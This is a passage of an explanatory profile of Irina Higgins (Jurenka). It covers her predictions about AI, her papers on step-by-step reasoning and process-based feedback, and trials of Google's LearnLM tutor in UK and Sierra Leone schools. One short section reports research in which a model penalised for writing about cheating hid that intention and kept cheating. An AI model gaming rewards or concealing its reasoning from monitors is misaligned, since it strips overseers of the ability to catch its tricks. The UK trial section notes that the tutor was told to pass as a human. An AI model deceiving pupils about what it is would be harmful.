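Her expectation about mathematics turned out to be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In November, Scott Aaronson announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that an AI system had settled this long-open question in quantum computing.

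In her defence, she was asked about the systems of 2020, and today's models differ from those in more than size. But she said that maths problems in general would stay hard, and AI now solves some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

She was right that merely combining narrow systems would not produce a general one. The strongest systems today are general models that handle many kinds of task. Even the thousands of agents that worked on Navier–Stokes were not a collection of the single-task programs she had in mind.

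Generalisation was also a good test because it stayed hard for years. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI models in unfamiliar game-like environments where they must work out the rules. At its release in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Models have made much of the progress she asked for, as far as is publicly known without β-VAE-style latents or a built-in split into symmetries.

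It is harder to say whether a new training objective was the breakthrough. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of a text. This is self-supervised learning, the direction she favoured, but researchers were already training models this way before the podcast. Much of the later progress came from using far more data and computing power with the same method, which counts against her view that scale was not the main thing.

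Developers also added reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems correctly, including maths problems. This important change of objective could count as the paradigm shift Higgins predicted, although she was looking for a new objective that didn't require a signal of whether the model was right. She had described learning with such a signal as the easier case.

Her claim that existing methods would not lead to AGI is also still open, because AI does not yet meet her definition, which requires it to be able to do almost any task. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a human professional on only 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test.

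## How did she move to language models and education, and what is her role now?

Higgins moved from images to language models around 2021 and worked on making their reasoning more reliable and easier to check. She began working on education in about 2022 and now leads a team at Google DeepMind that builds AI for learning.

In 2021 Higgins was still publishing on vision for robots and on models of physical motion. That December, DeepMind published *Scaling Language Models*, a paper on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Higgins was one of the paper's 80 authors, according to dblp. Jack Rae and colleagues reported that making a model larger helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and less with logic and mathematics. Higgins had made a similar prediction in 2020, when she said that abstract reasoning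 would remain hard even with more data and computing power.

Higgins was one of 80 authors on the Gopher paper, so it is hard to tell from the author list what she did. Her next two papers on language models are more informative, as both are about reasoning and she is the last author of each.

### One inference at a time

In *Selection-Inference* (2022), Antonia Creswell, Murray Shanahan and Higgins found that language models were fairly good at drawing a single conclusion from a few facts but struggled to chain several conclusions together. Their method splits the work into small steps:

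1. In the selection step, the model picks the facts it needs for one inference from those it has.
2. In the inference step, the model sees only the selected facts and draws one conclusion from them.
3. The program adds the conclusion to the list of facts, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the facts are "Tim is a frog", "frogs are green", "green animals are hard to see in grass" and a dozen irrelevant statements, and the question is whether Tim is hard to see in grass. The model first selects the two facts about frogs and concludes that Tim is green. In the next round it combines this with the fact about grass and concludes that Tim is hard to see there.

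The selection step can only choose from statements already on the list, so the model can't add a made-up fact at that stage. The inference step doesn't include the question, which makes it harder for the model to produce an answer first and a justification afterwards. The written steps are therefore the ones that produced the answer, and a reader who doubts the answer can check each step for a mistake.

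This method more than doubled the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters on ten logic tasks, using only five worked examples and no further training. The model also beat one 40 times its size that answered directly. But the tasks were artificial puzzles that came with all the necessary facts, whereas most real questions require finding the facts, which is often the hard part.

### Marking the answer or the working

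In the second paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato, Nate Kushman and colleagues, including Higgins, compared two ways to train a model to reason. Outcome-based feedback covers only whether the model's final answer is right, while process-based feedback covers whether each step is right.

The difference matters because a wrong method can give the right answer. If someone buys three packs of four pencils and gives two away, ten are left. A model that calculates 3 + 4 = 7 and then 7 + 3 = 10 also gets ten, and outcome-based feedback would reward it.

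The researchers used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems written in words, and measured both kinds of error.

| Type of error | Best earlier result | Best result in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Faulty reasoning, among solutions with the right answer | 14.0% | 3.4% |

Outcome-based feedback alone produced about as many right answers as process-based feedback and needed far less human labelling, but it was worse at preventing faulty reasoning. To reduce such errors, the team needed either process-based feedback or a reward model, a second network that learns to score solutions.

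A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right still gave scores that largely agreed with people's judgements of the steps. Uesato and colleagues suggested that it may be easier for a network to recognise sound working than to solve the problem itself and check the answer. This may not be true of other tasks, so the study doesn't show that people always have to mark every step.

The comparison is relevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A model trained only on outcomes learns whatever gets its results accepted, which can include tricks nobody notices. Checking the process gives people a chance to catch these tricks, especially when they can't easily tell whether the result is good.

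Later research has supported both sides. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and about 800,000 labels for individual steps. Their process-based reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-based one. In this study, process-based feedback also improved final answers, which it had barely done in the earlier one.

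But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 (2025) mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Its researchers listed process-based reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, partly because it was hard to define a step and judge whether it was right. Outcome-based training was enough to produce a very capable model, although this doesn't show whether its reasoning was sound.

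Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning could learn to hide its intention and keep cheating. Process-based feedback is therefore only safe if the model relies on the steps it writes down. Selection-Inference enforced this by design, unlike ordinary written reasoning.

### An AI tutor that doesn't just give answers

Uesato and colleagues had named education as a field where faulty reasoning does harm, because pupils need to learn the method. Higgins moved into that field soon afterwards. In her interview with Horn, she described herself as at most "a beginner learning scientist". She relied on the learning scientists on her team, a teacher it had just hired and another it consulted.

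Their first major paper was *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, by Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024). Higgins, who publishes on education as Irina Jurenka, shares first authorship equally with Markus Kunesch. The paper has more than 70 authors, including Shakir Mohamed, who had worked with her on the β-VAE.

The paper introduced LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Google's Gemini 1.0 model with extra training for one-to-one tutoring. It argued that developers train chatbots to be "helpful", which can work against learning. A helpful chatbot answers a homework question at once, so the student misses the practice. The student may also mistake having a good answer for understanding it, which the paper describes as an illusion of mastery.

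An experiment supports this concern. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave secondary-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 during maths practice. Students who used an ordinary chat interface did better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam than students who had no access to GPT-4. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided the harm.

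Jurenka and colleagues held two workshops in the UK to find out what a good tutor should do instead. One had 60 learners, mostly university students, and the other had 34 educators, mainly secondary-school teachers of science and maths. The learners often used AI already and felt more comfortable asking it for clarification than a human tutor, because they were less afraid of being judged. The educators were more sceptical, worrying about invented facts, cheating and long blocks of text that ignored the pupil's level. They also warned that learners might become dependent on AI.

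In a smaller study, three adults took an online Python course with what looked like an AI tutor, while researchers secretly wrote its replies. The learners wanted short messages, small steps and frequent checks of what they knew. They didn't want the tutor to give too much away, because they were proud of working things out themselves. In interviews, teachers and academics similarly said that a tutor should avoid revealing solutions too early, ask questions to find misunderstandings, and notice when someone is struggling.

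The team turned principles like these into seven benchmarks, some scored by people and others automatically. Educators preferred LearnLM-Tutor to Gemini 1.0 with a carefully written tutoring prompt on most of the teaching qualities they rated. This was a fair way to judge whether the extra training was worthwhile, but it measured whether the tutor seemed to teach well rather than how much anyone learned.

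LearnLM-Tutor's successor, described in *LearnLM* (2024), came out in December 2024. Google's team gave up the idea of building one definition of good teaching into the model. They included instructions in the training examples on how the tutor should teach, so the model learned to follow whatever approach a teacher or developer asked for. Google Cloud reported that education experts significantly preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in simulated lessons. Google then built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5, and the Gemini app now has a tutoring feature called Guided Learning.

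### The trial in UK schools

Google and Eedi, which runs an online maths platform, first tested LearnLM with pupils in a randomised trial in May and June 2025. They published the results that November, and a preprint, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), followed in December. Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind and Bibi Groot of Eedi led the research. Higgins is one of 13 core contributors from Google, who are listed alphabetically.

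The 165 pupils were aged 13 to 15 and came from five schools. When a pupil in the control group got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform showed a prewritten hint. Pupils in the other group got a tutor by text chat, and each session was randomly assigned to have the tutor either work alone or supervise LearnLM. In supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted every message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

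| Result | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The trial's main result was a 5.5-point advantage for LearnLM over human tutors on the next topic. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the result doesn't rule out that LearnLM had no advantage. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. There is much stronger evidence that both kinds of tutoring were better than written hints for correcting mistakes.

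Tutors accepted 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Tutors stepped in most often because of pace. LearnLM kept asking probing questions after pupils had understood and wanted to move on, which frustrated some of them. A qualified teacher read every message, so the trial did not test LearnLM unsupervised, and it measured only short-term progress in maths. Eedi planned a larger trial with four groups, due to run until July 2026, according to Mr Barton Maths Podcast's *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*.

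### The trial in Sierra Leone

The next trial, described in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), was larger and ran without a tutor checking each message. It involved 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Higgins is again a core contributor, one of 16 from Google, and McKee led the report. He leads evaluations for Google DeepMind's AI for Education team, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Kevin McKee*.

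Half of the classes in each school and grade used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which group a student was in.

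Classes with Guided Learning gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. In Google DeepMind's announcement, Ghahramani (2026) described the gain as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that a typical year in comparable countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, which is why a gain made in eight weeks can equal more than a year of progress.

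Stronger students benefited more. The gain rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation in a student's starting score, so a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. The researchers said they had wanted the opposite, and suspected that motivation, reading and digital skills were holding weaker students back.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Gemini itself. The classes that used it were given tablets or computers, planned group work and a monitor at the school who kept the devices running. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training does not explain the gain, but the trial compared the whole package with ordinary lessons. Isolating Gemini's effect would require another group with the same devices and lesson structure but no AI.

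### Mixed results elsewhere

Other research from 2026 is mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used existing activity logs from ALEKS, an online learning platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built. The researchers did not assign students to groups at random, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial would be.

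Some results are more encouraging. In a trial described in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI, and their students gained 0.32 standard deviations on exams that were mostly supervised and on paper. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test.

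An AI tutor can only help students who use it. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built Gemini into lessons, 69% of students in those classes reached the intended 12 hours of use. Ghahramani compared this with about 5% for voluntary educational technology. But use doesn't guarantee learning. In Bastani's trial, students with the ordinary chat interface did worse in the exam. The positive result from Sierra Leone therefore may not carry over to other schools or tutors.

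### Her views on teachers and AI

According to Horn's summary of their conversation, Higgins wants AI to support teachers, whose role she sees as irreplaceable. She had discussed the subject at more length with the mathematician Hannah Fry in Google DeepMind's podcast *AI in the Classroom with Irina Jurenka* (2024). OneCerebral's *AI in EdTech*, a newsletter summary of the podcast, reports that she said no single teaching strategy works for everyone. She wanted teachers to be able to adjust a tutor to their own style and to the culture around a subject, for example when a history lesson touches on sensitive events. LearnLM took this approach two months later.

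She also saw risks. Students might rely on AI for answers and believe they had mastered something they hadn't. They might also form a false sense of connection with a tutor that seems human, so she thought it should be clear to them that they are dealing with a machine.

The UK trial seems to conflict with that last view. LearnLM was instructed to use a human tutor's name and not to let pupils know it was a bot, and the screen looked the same whether or not AI was drafting the messages. But a real tutor approved every message, and pupils had learned beforehand that their tutors might use AI. The same instructions would be plainly deceptive without a human supervisor.

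### Her current role

Higgins joined DeepMind as a research scientist. By 2024 she was a research lead, the title she had at that year's ASU+GSV Summit and on the podcast with Fry. She is listed as AI in Education Research Lead on the newest dated page, *Irina Higgins Jurenka*, which Harvard's Kempner Institute published to announce a talk on 23 January 2026. The page uses both surnames, which confirms that Irina Higgins and Irina Jurenka are the same person.

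An undated OECD event page lists her as Research Director. A director usually ranks above a lead, so she was probably promoted after January 2026, but she may have held both titles at the same time.
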